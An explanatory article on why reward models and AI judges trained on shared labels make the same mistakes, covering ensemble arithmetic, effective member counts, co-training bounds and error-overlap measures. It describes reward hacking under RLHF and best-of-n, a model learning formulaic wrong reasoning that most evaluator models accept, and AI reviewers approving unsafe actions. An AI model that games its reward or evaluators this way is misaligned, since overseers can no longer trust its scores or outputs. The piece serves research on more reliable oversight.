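# Making supervision sources independent so that agreement between models means something again

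## How every model in an ensemble comes to make the same mistake

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models that answer the same question so that people can compare or combine their answers. Averaging the answers is usually more accurate than relying on one model, and disagreement is a sign that at least one model is wrong. That sign has become more valuable as language models take on work that nobody has time to check answer by answer. But it depends on the models making different mistakes, and models that learned from the same human judgments often make the same ones. One family of remedies therefore changes the supervision, meaning the judgments from which a model learns what counts as a good answer. If different people, with different instructions and tools, supply the judgments for each model, the models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

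### Labels, preference pairs and reward models

Supervised training uses labelled examples. A label is the answer a model should learn to give, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a region of a scan. The label source is the people, instructions, tools or procedure that produced a set of labels. Open-ended tasks such as drafting an email have no single right answer, so developers collect preference pairs instead. For each pair, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one.

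From thousands of these pairs developers train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a number for how good the response is. A reward model usually begins as a copy of a pretrained language model, its base model, with a small added part that produces the score. The usual training rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), its predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

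$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73% for the higher-scoring response. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' labels as closely as possible. The formula has no term for quality, so the reward model fits whatever led annotators to choose one response over the other.

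Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model to write responses that score highly. Both methods select for high scores, so they also favor responses that the reward model overrates, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

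Disagreement between models can help catch errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models and scored each response by their average minus a penalty proportional to the variance among their scores. A bad response that one model overrates then loses its advantage because the others score it low. The same idea works without a reward model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second model process the first model's answer once, and uses the mismatch to predict errors better than the first model's own uncertainty does. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a migration task in which a wrong translation passed acceptance and was discovered only because a second model, tried for cost reasons, gave a different result. The same paper calls agreement weak evidence of correctness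 because models share training data and defaults.

### Random and systematic label error

Human labels contain many errors, or at least many conflicts. Coste and colleagues report that annotators of preference pairs typically agree 60 to 75% of the time. The harm depends less on how many labels are wrong than on the pattern of the errors.

If one response in each pair is truly better, annotators may still mark the wrong one at random, through haste or misclicks. Even if they do so in a quarter of cases, regardless of what the responses contain, three quarters of the labels favour the better response. The best-fitting reward model therefore still scores it higher, though its lead shrinks to about 1.1 points. With a finite dataset, some error remains, and ensemble members that see the same flipped labels share it, but it shrinks as the dataset grows.

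Networks can tolerate a lot of random label noise. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and still reached over 90% accuracy. This is possible because 100 random labels spread over ten digits come to about ten each, so the clean label gives the right digit about eleven labels against ten for every other. Training with this much noise did require a larger dataset.

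Systematic label error correlates with some recognisable feature of the item. If annotators mark the longer response as better whenever they are unsure, then length predicts the label, and a model that fits the labels well must learn to use length. More data from the same source only makes the model fit this habit more closely. In medical imaging, *Label noise in segmentation networks* (2021) found that networks were fully or partly robust to unbiased errors in the outlines that annotators draw, but sensitive to biased ones. Rolnick and colleagues reported that their networks also withstood wrong labels biased towards easily confused classes. The most likely explanation for the difference is that bias does little damage while most labels are right, but harms the model when most labels are wrong for some kind of item that it can recognise.

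In training with automatic checkers, a program such as a set of unit tests replaces the annotator. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) observes that earlier studies modelled a checker's errors as random flips, whereas a model in training can learn to trigger systematic errors. But according to the synthesis in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), some systematic errors are harmless. Leaky tests for a set of programming problems inflated the reward during training without changing accuracy on held-out problems. Wrong reference answers drawn from the model's own typical errors, however, lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the labels and by 9.8 points at 100%. So a systematic error does most harm where a model can easily reproduce it and earn reward for doing so.

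### Five reward models and one padded answer

An invented example shows what this does to an ensemble. Suppose the annotators behave as if a correct answer were worth 1 point and every 100 words were worth 0.8. Five reward models train on their labels. Each starts from different random numbers and goes through the data in a different order, so their final weights differ slightly. Then a user asks which planet has the shortest year. One response correctly names Mercury in 20 words. Another names Venus and pads the answer to 220 words with general remarks about orbits.

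| Reward model | Points for being correct | Points per 100 words | Score of the short right answer | Score of the padded wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 1.24 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.98 |

All five models score the wrong answer higher, and its average is 1.76, against 1.16 for the other answer. It still wins if we use only the lowest of the five scores (1.54 against 1.08) or subtract a standard deviation from the average (about 1.60 against 1.10). The models' scores vary more for the wrong answer, which is padded, so subtracting the standard deviation narrows the gap, but far too little to change the ranking.

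The excess weight on length is the five models' shared error, or common-mode error, meaning the part of the error that all members have in common on an input. Each model's deviation from that shared part is its individual error. If the annotators had instead misclicked at random, the models' weights on length would have scattered around zero. One model might have ended up with a weight of 0.6 points per 100 words by chance and ranked the padded answer first, but the other four would have outvoted it, and the disagreement would have been a sign that the ranking needed checking.

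Real annotators favour longer responses much less strongly than these invented ones do. In the preference data from *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that annotators tended to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate, but the shorter one when it was very large. An experiment from 2023 shows whether such a slight preference can mislead a whole ensemble.

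### Twenty-five reward models on the same labels

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) separated the differences between reward models that arise in pretraining from those that arise in fine-tuning. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. The seed determined the model's starting weights and which sample of a common text corpus it trained on. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same labelled data, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news accurately enough to stay true to the source. The first two used human preference pairs, and the third used labels for whether one text follows from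 another.

The 25 models looked interchangeable on held-out data similar to their training data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on the Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the spread was similarly small for the other tasks and model sizes.

The reward models disagreed more on shifted data. Each of the largest ones chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries. Two models that shared a pretraining run chose the same summary 43% of the time, and two from different runs did so 26% of the time, where chance would give under 2%. A reward model gave its own favourites an average score of 2.88, while models from the same pretraining run gave them 2.63 and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed thus shared much of the overrating. The researchers also sampled five responses per prompt at regular intervals during RLHF and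 compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Rank correlation fell as training went on, and it fell most when the penalty for moving the language model away from its starting point was weak. It was also lower for pairs with different pretraining.

Ensembles helped because their members made somewhat different errors. Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on annotated Reddit summaries. With best-of-64 selection, the summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the language model's ordinary output 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. When the researchers instead used a prompted PaLM 2 model without that training, they found more reward hacking under RLHF, so the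 judge trained on the same labels had understated the problem.

Then came the failures that no averaging removed. Using the ensemble of different pretrainings, the researchers identified five changes in the language model's output after RLHF:

- On the assistant task, about half of all replies became lists, although lists made up roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the training data.
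- Reddit summaries doubled in length, where annotators had shown only a slight preference for longer ones.
- The same summaries copied passages from the post that were about twice as long, again after a slight preference in the labels.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- They also dropped numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

Training against the individual members produced much the same drift, though for lists only three of the five reached the ensemble's level. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the language model's outputs far from anything the annotators saw, into a region where every reward model extrapolates wrongly in the same way. Length and copying fit the padded-answer example, since every member learned a small skew in the labels and optimisation magnified it. Lists fit it less well, because the labels showed no visible preference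 for them. Some of the shared error must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the common architecture and pretraining corpus. The experiment cannot separate these sources, because the members of each ensemble all learned from one set of labels.

Coste and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result the same year. Conservative ways of combining scores practically eliminated overoptimisation under best-of-n selection. Their design largely explains the difference. A large "gold" reward model supplied the preference labels and also scored the outcome, and the only label errors were random flips of 25% of the pairs. Measured against the gold model, the labels contained no systematic error for the five ensemble members to share.

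### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The T5 experiment used models that were small and old even for 2023, so newer models may not fail in the same ways. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them near the top of a current leaderboard. Several of the newer ones penalised verbose correct answers, apparently because their developers had worked to remove the earlier bias toward length. All five shared other faults. On questions that a reward model otherwise got right, a wrong suggestion from the user led it to score the wrong answer highest in 24 to 63% of cases. All five also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated bluntly than when they were hedged. These results show that the five models err in the same direction, but not that they fail on the same questions.

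The central finding has held up in settings quite unlike the original. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained on school mathematics, with the average verdict of four evaluator models from four developers as its reward. Accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward kept climbing, because the model had found formulaic patterns of reasoning that most evaluators accepted even when the solutions were wrong. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six language models simulate survey respondents in 12 countries and compared the results with real surveys. The six models shared 58% of the variance of their errors. Disagreement between the models could not reveal this shared part, but it still helped identify invalid estimates. An invalid estimate of a country's answers showed more disagreement than a valid one about 71% of the time, compared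 with 50% by chance.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores from inside an ensemble cannot reveal an error shared by all its members without further assumptions or a judgment from outside. *Judging the Judges* (2026) discards the responses on which its AI judges disagree most, but cautions that this filter may remove the cases where one judge correctly noticed a danger that the others missed.

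These later studies show that models from different families still share errors, so a common cause can arise in more than one place. None of them isolates the labels as the cause.

### Where members can share a cause of error

Between a question and a reward model's score lie at least six layers, and a common cause in any one of them is enough.

1. The items, meaning the prompts and responses that annotators see. A single language model wrote the responses in the assistant data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, so no reward model learned how people would judge a different style.
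2. The instructions. A guideline that asks for "thorough" answers pushes everyone who follows it towards length, and hiring more annotators does not help.
3. The people. An annotator pool is a group of labellers recruited, instructed and equipped together. *BA-DPO* (2026) models each annotator's bias as a pool-wide average plus a personal deviation. Personal deviations tend to cancel in a large pool, which leaves the average for every model to learn.
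4. The labelling tools, including the order in which a screen shows two responses and any AI system that suggests or supplies labels. In *Cheems*, GPT-4o generally favoured the response that came later, while human annotators showed no significant preference for position.
5. The base model. Reward models built on one pretrained model inherit its representations, and some of its blind spots, whatever labels they later receive.
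6. Human judgment itself. Two annotator pools on different continents, with different guidelines and software, still consist of people. If most people find a confident falsehood more convincing than a hesitant truth, both pools will label it the better answer.

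## What agreement proves when errors are shared

If a wrong answer deserves 0 points, the five reward models in the padded-answer example overrated it by 1.76 points on average. Averaging their scores cancels each model's deviation from the average but leaves the 1.76-point error, and comparing the scores shows only the deviations. We can split any ensemble's error into a shared part and an individual part in this way, and use the split to calculate exactly how much evidence agreement provides.

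### Shared and individual error in a score

Suppose that J reward models score a response whose true quality is q. Afrin and Shihab write the score from model j as

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

Here c is the error that all J models share on that response, and u_j is the individual error of model j. Both vary between responses, average zero over the possible responses to a prompt, and are independent of each other. The individual errors are also independent between models and have the same variance, Var(u). The formula omits any error that adds the same amount to every response to a prompt, because such an error cannot change which response wins.

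The ensemble's score R is the average of the J scores. Since c occurs in all of them, averaging leaves it as it was. The individual errors partly cancel, and the variance of their average is Var(u)/J. The variance of the ensemble's error is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(R - q) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Disagreement, D, is the average squared distance between the members' scores and R. When we subtract R from a member's score, both q and c drop out, and what remains is the member's individual error minus the average individual error. That difference has variance Var(u) − 2Var(u)/J + Var(u)/J, so

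$$E[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The shared error c does not occur in this formula at all. The table applies both formulas to ensembles of five models.

| Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the ensemble's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 4.02 | 0.08 |

Judged by disagreement alone, the first three ensembles would look equally good and the fourth would look best, even though the third has 21 times the error variance of the first. High disagreement can be just as misleading. If one model scores every response to a prompt one point higher than the other models do, measured disagreement rises, but that model's ranking of the responses doesn't change.

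Best-of-n selection favours overrated responses, so it makes the shared error more harmful. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the ensemble's errors follow a normal distribution with variance v, the winner among K responses is overrated by at most √(2v ln K) points on average. For the ensemble in the second row, this limit is 3.2 points with 64 responses. Adding more members could lower it to 2.9 points at best, whereas removing the shared error from the five existing members would lower it to 1.3.

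### The effective number of members

The same quantities give the correlation between two members' errors, which is the shared part of the variance as a fraction of the whole:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

With σ² for a single member's total error variance, the variance of the ensemble's error becomes σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J. An ensemble of n independent members would have σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of members, the number of independent members whose average would be as accurate as that of the correlated ones:

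$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Survey statisticians have long used the same correction, called the "design effect", for samples in which people from the same household or village tend to answer alike.

| Error correlation ρ | 3 members | 10 members | 100 members | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
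| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

With a correlation of 0.5, adding ninety members to an ensemble of ten raises the effective number from 1.8 to 2.0. Keeping the original ten and lowering the correlation to 0.25 raises it to 3.1. This arithmetic favors changing the supervision over training more models on the same labels. Real ensembles can be near the bottom of the table. Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective number of about 1.5 for panels of four judges.

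### Three members and a yes/no question

Many ensembles return verdicts rather than scores, and people want to know how likely a unanimous verdict is to be right. The diagnostic value of agreement is how much it raises that probability.

If three models each answer yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of items and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%. They therefore agree on 52% of items, and when they agree, their answer is right 51.2/52 = 98.5% of the time, compared with 80% for a single model.

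Now suppose that a common cause, such as a misleading guideline, makes all three wrong on 10% of items. To keep each member's overall accuracy at 80%, the members must be right on 8/9, or 88.9%, of the remaining items, where their errors are still independent. With k for the share of items that the common cause affects and a for the members' accuracy on the rest, the probability that a unanimous answer is right is

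$$\frac{(1-k)\,a^J}{k + (1-k)\left(a^J + (1-a)^J\right)}$$

| Three members, each 80% accurate | Independent errors | Common cause on 5% of items | Common cause on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 56.7% | 63.2% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Unanimous answer is right | 98.5% | 91.3% | 86.2% |
| Majority in a 2–1 split is right | 80.0% | 84.2% | 88.9% |

The common cause makes wrong unanimous answers more than twelve times as frequent. It also raises the share of all items with unanimous answers from 52% to 73%, so an observer who measured quality by agreement would think the ensemble had improved.

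When a common cause misleads all three members 10% of the time, the majority in a 2–1 split is more likely to be right than a unanimous vote, because a dissent shows that the cause was absent. Halving the rate to 5% makes unanimous answers more reliable than splits again, at 91.3% against 84.2%. Removing half of a common cause can therefore help a lot, though unanimous answers remain well short of the 98.5% that independent members would reach.

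### Why ten members in agreement convince less than three

With ten members instead of three and the same 10% chance of a shared error, a unanimous answer is right only 73.5% of the time, which is lower than each member's own accuracy of 80%.

When the common cause is absent, each of the ten members is right 88.9% of the time, so all ten are right on only 0.889¹⁰ = 30.8% of those items, or 27.7% of all items. On the 10% of items where the common cause acts, all members give the same wrong answer, however many there are. The ten members are therefore unanimous on 37.7% of items, with 27.7 points right and 10 wrong. Adding members lowers the first figure but not the second. In this example, the probability that a unanimous answer is right peaks at 86.5% with two members and falls to 46% with twenty.

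The ten-member ensemble is still more accurate overall than the three-member one, with a majority vote that is right on 89.8% of items compared with 86.9%. When at least one of the ten members dissents, the majority is right 99.6% of the time. But unanimity is no longer a useful sign that an answer needs no checking.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found this effect wherever a rare hidden failure can affect all the evidence at once. One example is a laboratory test of whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. The test is normally wrong 30% of the time, but for 1% of pots a manufacturing quirk makes it come out "British" 90% of the time, whatever the pot's origin. Confidence in a British origin is highest after five "British" results and no Italian ones. Further "British" results make it more likely that the pot has the quirk, and confidence falls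 back towards 50%. For police line-ups, they assumed that one in ten thousand is so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Under that assumption, ten witnesses who all pick the suspect are weaker evidence of guilt than three who all do. They also cite an ancient Jewish law under which a court acquitted a defendant if all the judges condemned him.

How confidence changes as evidence accumulates depends on what the failure does. The failed pot test carries no information, so confidence returns to where it started. In the yes/no example, the common cause always makes the members wrong, so confidence falls further, towards zero. Gunn and colleagues note that if a failed test still discriminates a little, confidence dips but eventually climbs towards certainty.

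Real causes of error seldom mislead every voter every time, and a small difference in how often they do can greatly change how reliable unanimous answers are. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) considers nine voters who each err 20% of the time, except on the 10% of items where a shared failure raises their error rate. If the failure raises the rate to 80%, 10% of unanimous answers are wrong. If it raises the rate to 90%, 24.3% are wrong. The error rate of the majority vote hardly changes, rising from 11.6% to 11.8%.

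What a unanimous vote indicates depends on how often voters agree during a failure compared with other times. At an error rate of 80% during a failure, nine voters agree 13.4% of the time, the same rate as at other times, but on the wrong answer. A unanimous vote is then no evidence about whether a failure has occurred. At an error rate of 90%, they agree in 38.7% of failures, so a unanimous vote becomes evidence that one has occurred.

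This affects which answers a person should check. Suppose a checker who errs 2% of the time can look at about a quarter of the cases. With the weaker shared failure, checking the closest votes lowers the error rate to 7.9%, compared with 9.1% for random checking. With the stronger one, checking the closest votes gives an error rate of 10.0%, compared with 9.4% for random checking and 6.7% for checking unanimous votes first. These are exact results for an invented set of voters. To use them, a developer would first have to know how strong the shared failures are.

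### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

A higher effective number of members does not necessarily make a unanimous answer more likely to be right. In the example with the 10% common cause, the correlation between two members' errors is 0.44, which gives an effective number of 1.6 for three members and 2.0 for ten. Ten members are better by this measure, but their unanimous answers are right less often. Two independent members with 80% accuracy would be right in 94.1% of the cases where they agreed, compared with 73.5% for these ten. The formula describes the error of an average, whereas unanimous mistakes depend on how often all members are wrong on the same item.

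Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that two ensembles of three or more models can match in every member's accuracy and every pairwise correlation and still differ in how often all members are wrong together. For three members with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.44, that rate can lie anywhere between 2.2% and 11.1% of items. The members agree equally often throughout this range, but the accuracy of their unanimous answers falls from 97% to 85% as the rate rises.

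In Chen's data, all 67 models, from 21 developers, failed on 5.2% of the competition mathematics problems in the benchmark MATH-500, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% is based on only 17 problems, with a confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a wrong entry in the answer key would also look like a failure of all 67 models. Still, the result suggests that estimating joint failures from pairs alone can give too low a figure.

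### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

So far we have assumed that the size of the common cause is known. In practice, a developer has only the members' answers, which are not enough to determine it.

The proof in Afrin and Shihab's preprint takes only a few lines. Choose any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero, for example one that is high for long responses and low for short ones. Now redefine true quality as q + h and the shared error as c − h. Every member's score becomes

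$$(q + h) + (c - h) + u_j = q + c + u_j$$

which is the score it had before. No score has changed, so no average, correlation or measure of disagreement computed from the scores has changed either. On one description the reward models overrate long answers. On the other, long answers really are better and the models are right to reward them. Both fit any amount of score data equally well.

An even simpler version of the yes/no example keeps every vote the same but reverses the correct answer on the 10% of items where all three members were wrong. Those items are now easy ones that all three get right. Each member's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and a unanimous answer is right 99.8% of the time instead of 86.2%. The votes are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to tell the cases apart. Adding members doesn't help, because their votes on those items would also be consistent with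 both cases.

The same ambiguity affects methods that look for bad labellers by comparing them with the rest. In *ALIVE*, Zhang, Wang and Tian (2026) exclude a labeller only after strong statistical evidence that it disagrees with the majority unusually often, and they state that they do not treat such disagreement as ground truth. If most labellers share a bias, the one that stands out may be the one without it.

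To separate c from q, a developer needs either an anchor (a judgment from outside the ensemble) or an assumption about how the errors arise. When we measure the members against an anchor, the anchor's own errors look exactly like a mistake that all members share. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose comparing the members with two anchors whose errors are unrelated. A human anchor has a further limit, because part of c may come from one annotator pool and part from mistakes that people in general make.

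### When disagreement does bound error

The assumption that makes disagreement informative comes from the theory of co-training, a method for learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Two classifiers are each trained on a different kind of information, or "view", about the same items, and each labels more examples for the other. For web pages, one view is the text on the page and the other is the text of the links pointing to it.

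Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved that under certain conditions the disagreement between two such classifiers limits how often each can be wrong. Take the items to which the second classifier gives a certain label, and let d be the share of them on which the first classifier gives a different one. With enough unlabelled items, the first classifier's error rate for that label is at most

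$$\frac{d}{1 - 2d}$$

A disagreement rate of 5% thus guarantees an error rate of at most 5.6%, and a disagreement rate of 10% guarantees at most 12.5%. The bound reaches 100% when the disagreement rate is one third, so it gives no information at that rate or above.

The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The two views must be independent given the true label. Once we know what kind of page it is, the words on it must give no further hint about the words in the links.
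- For every label, the classifiers must agree more often than they disagree, by a margin that allows for chance. The margin is larger for small samples and for complicated classifiers.
- Unlabelled data can reveal the groups into which the items fall, but not which name belongs to which group. Two classifiers that had swapped "yes" and "no" throughout would agree just as well, so a few labelled examples must settle the names.

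A simplified case shows why the theorem works and how it fails. If two members have the same error rate e on yes/no questions and their errors are independent, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). A measured disagreement of 32% then means the error rate is either 20% or 80%, and a few labelled items are enough to tell which. Under the 10% common cause, however, two members with 80% accuracy disagree on 17.8% of items, so the same calculation would put their error rate at 9.9%, about half the true 20%.

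Dasgupta and colleagues explain the result in terms of information. If two classifiers are independent given the truth, their answers can be related only through the truth, so strong agreement means that both have captured a lot of it. A common cause other than the truth can also make their answers agree. For reward models trained on labels from one pool of annotators, that common cause is closer to "what these annotators would mark" than to quality. Their agreement is good evidence that they have learned the annotators' habits, whether or not those habits track quality.

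*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) showed that the votes of three independent yes/no classifiers are enough to work out how accurate each one is. Three classifiers can vote in eight patterns. The frequencies of these patterns determine the share of "yes" items in the sample and each classifier's accuracy on each label, leaving only the same choice between two mirror-image solutions.

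They also derived a test of the independence assumption. The true share of "yes" items in a finite sample is a ratio of two whole numbers, so if the calculation returns a number with an irreducible square root, the classifiers' errors cannot have been independent. The researchers expect some correlation in any real sample, so the test would reject nearly every real ensemble without indicating how serious the problem is. It can also miss dependence when the classifiers are equally accurate and all the correlations between them are equal, which is roughly the pattern a single common cause produces. If half the items in the worked example are "yes" items and the members err equally often on both labels, the votes exactly match those expected from three independent members with 90.1% accuracy.

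The co-training bound rests on an independence assumption that its own paper describes as "at best only approximately true in practice". Later work has relaxed this assumption. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) reports Abney's finding that co-training can also succeed with weakly dependent views. For cases where each view is good enough to learn the task on its own, Balcan and colleagues replaced independence with a milder condition on the data, called expansion. These results concern whether the two classifiers can improve each other. They do not show that agreement is trustworthy between models that learned the same wrong labels, and Wang and Zhou's analysis assumes that the initial labels are correct.

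Independence given the truth is thus the standard for attempts to make supervision more diverse, even if no real ensemble fully meets it. Separate sources help when they turn part of the shared error into individual error, which averaging reduces and disagreement reveals. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three AI reviewers working from corrupted evidence, with two votes needed to approve an action. When only the models differed, the group still approved unsafe actions 96.8% of the time, compared with 97.3% for identical models. When the reviewers drew on separate evidence, unsafe approvals fell to 6.7% and the rate of disagreement rose from 25.8% to 90.8%. The simulation assumed that separate evidence would not carry the same fault. Whether separate label sources come close to that in practice has to be measured.

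## Measuring how many errors two models share

To find out how many errors two models share, researchers give both the same questions and mark the answers against gold labels, the answers they treat as correct. Several measures summarise the result, and ten made-up multiple-choice questions with four options each are enough to show how these measures differ.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
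|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label | B | D | A | C | B | A | D | C | A | B |
| Model X | B | D | A | C | B | C | A | D | B | B |
| Model Y | B | D | A | C | B | C | A | B | A | D |

Each model gets six questions right. Both are wrong on questions 6, 7 and 8, and they choose the same wrong option on 6 and 7.

### Four measures of overlap

The correlation of error indicators, or phi, records each answer as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and correlates the two lists. With e₁ and e₂ for the models' error rates,

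$$\phi = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}$$

X and Y are both wrong on 30% of the questions, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would both be wrong on 16%. Phi is therefore 0.14/0.24 = 0.58. The formula for the effective number of members uses this correlation.

The same-wrong-answer rate covers only the questions that both models get wrong. X and Y both get three questions wrong and choose the same option on two of them, or 67%. Models that picked at random among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time.

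Error inconsistency is the share of all questions on which exactly one of the two models is right. Here it is 20%, compared with 48% for independent models that are 60% accurate. Unlike the other measures, it falls as the overlap grows.

Chance-adjusted similarity, or CAPA, comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It compares how often the models choose the same option, c_obs, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would, c_exp:

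$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

X and Y choose the same option on 70% of the questions. Independent models with the same accuracy would both be right on 36% and both wrong on 16%. They would choose the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, so they would agree on 41.3% of the questions overall. CAPA is then (0.70 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413) = 0.287/0.587 = 0.49.

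| Measure | X and Y | If they had also matched on question 8 | Independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Same-wrong-answer rate | 67% | 100% | 33% |
| Error inconsistency | 20% | 20% | 48% |
| CAPA | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0 |

Phi and error inconsistency do not depend on which wrong answer a model gives. This loses no information with preference pairs, because each pair has only one wrong label. For the same reason, the same-wrong-answer rate is always 100% on preference pairs, so it is useless there.

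In its full form, CAPA uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. It therefore takes account of how little two models differ when one gives an option 49% and the other 51%, even though they may choose different answers. But using probabilities also makes CAPA sensitive to confidence. Two identical copies of a model that gave both answers 50% on every yes/no question would have a CAPA of 0. If a change in training makes models less confident, CAPA can fall without any change in what they get wrong.

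### Why accuracy has to stay fixed

Raw agreement, the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, depends heavily on accuracy. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of questions, and two that are each 50% accurate agree on 50%. Better labels can therefore raise agreement just by making both models more accurate. Error inconsistency has the same weakness because it is 100% minus raw agreement.

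Differences in accuracy between models can distort a result, as Goel and colleagues show. They had nine language models judge free-text answers from other models, and found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, but it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, when the researchers held the accuracy of the judged models constant.

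Phi corrects for chance agreement, but it can still mislead. In the earlier example, three members are each 80% accurate, and a common cause makes all of them wrong on 10% of yes/no items. Suppose a new training method makes each member reverse a random 10% of its answers and changes nothing else.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each member | 80% | 74% |
| Phi | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Effective number of members | 1.6 | 2.0 |
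| Error inconsistency | 17.8% | 29.4% |
| Any two members both wrong | 11.1% | 11.3% |
| Majority vote is right | 86.9% | 81.9% |
| Unanimous answer is right | 86.2% | 85.9% |

The members have become much more independent as measured by phi, the effective number and error inconsistency, but the ensemble is worse because the method added individual errors without removing any shared ones. Separate label sources could easily do the same if each model receives fewer or noisier labels than before. A fair test compares ensembles whose members are about equally accurate, and reports both how often members are wrong together and how correlated their errors are.

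Unequal accuracy within a pair also limits phi. If one model is 90% accurate and the other 70%, phi cannot exceed 0.51, even when the weaker model repeats every mistake of the stronger one.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) nearly met this standard in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They tested three small models with two prompts each on the same 1,178 preference pairs, before and after fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Average accuracy barely changed, from 61.3% to 62.0%, while the mean error correlation fell from 0.174 to 0.153. The training made the errors slightly more independent, but far too little to change how much evidence a vote provides.

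Lower error correlation helps when the models are similarly accurate. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Chen compared three samples from the best model, whose errors correlated at 0.80, with answers from three different models of similar accuracy, whose errors correlated at 0.42. The mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average. But when Chen formed all 455 trios from 15 models without matching their accuracy, majority voting was on average 10 points less accurate than the best member of the trio.

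### How much overlap a remedy has to beat

Models share many errors even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models chose the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% expected by chance. On HuggingFace, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

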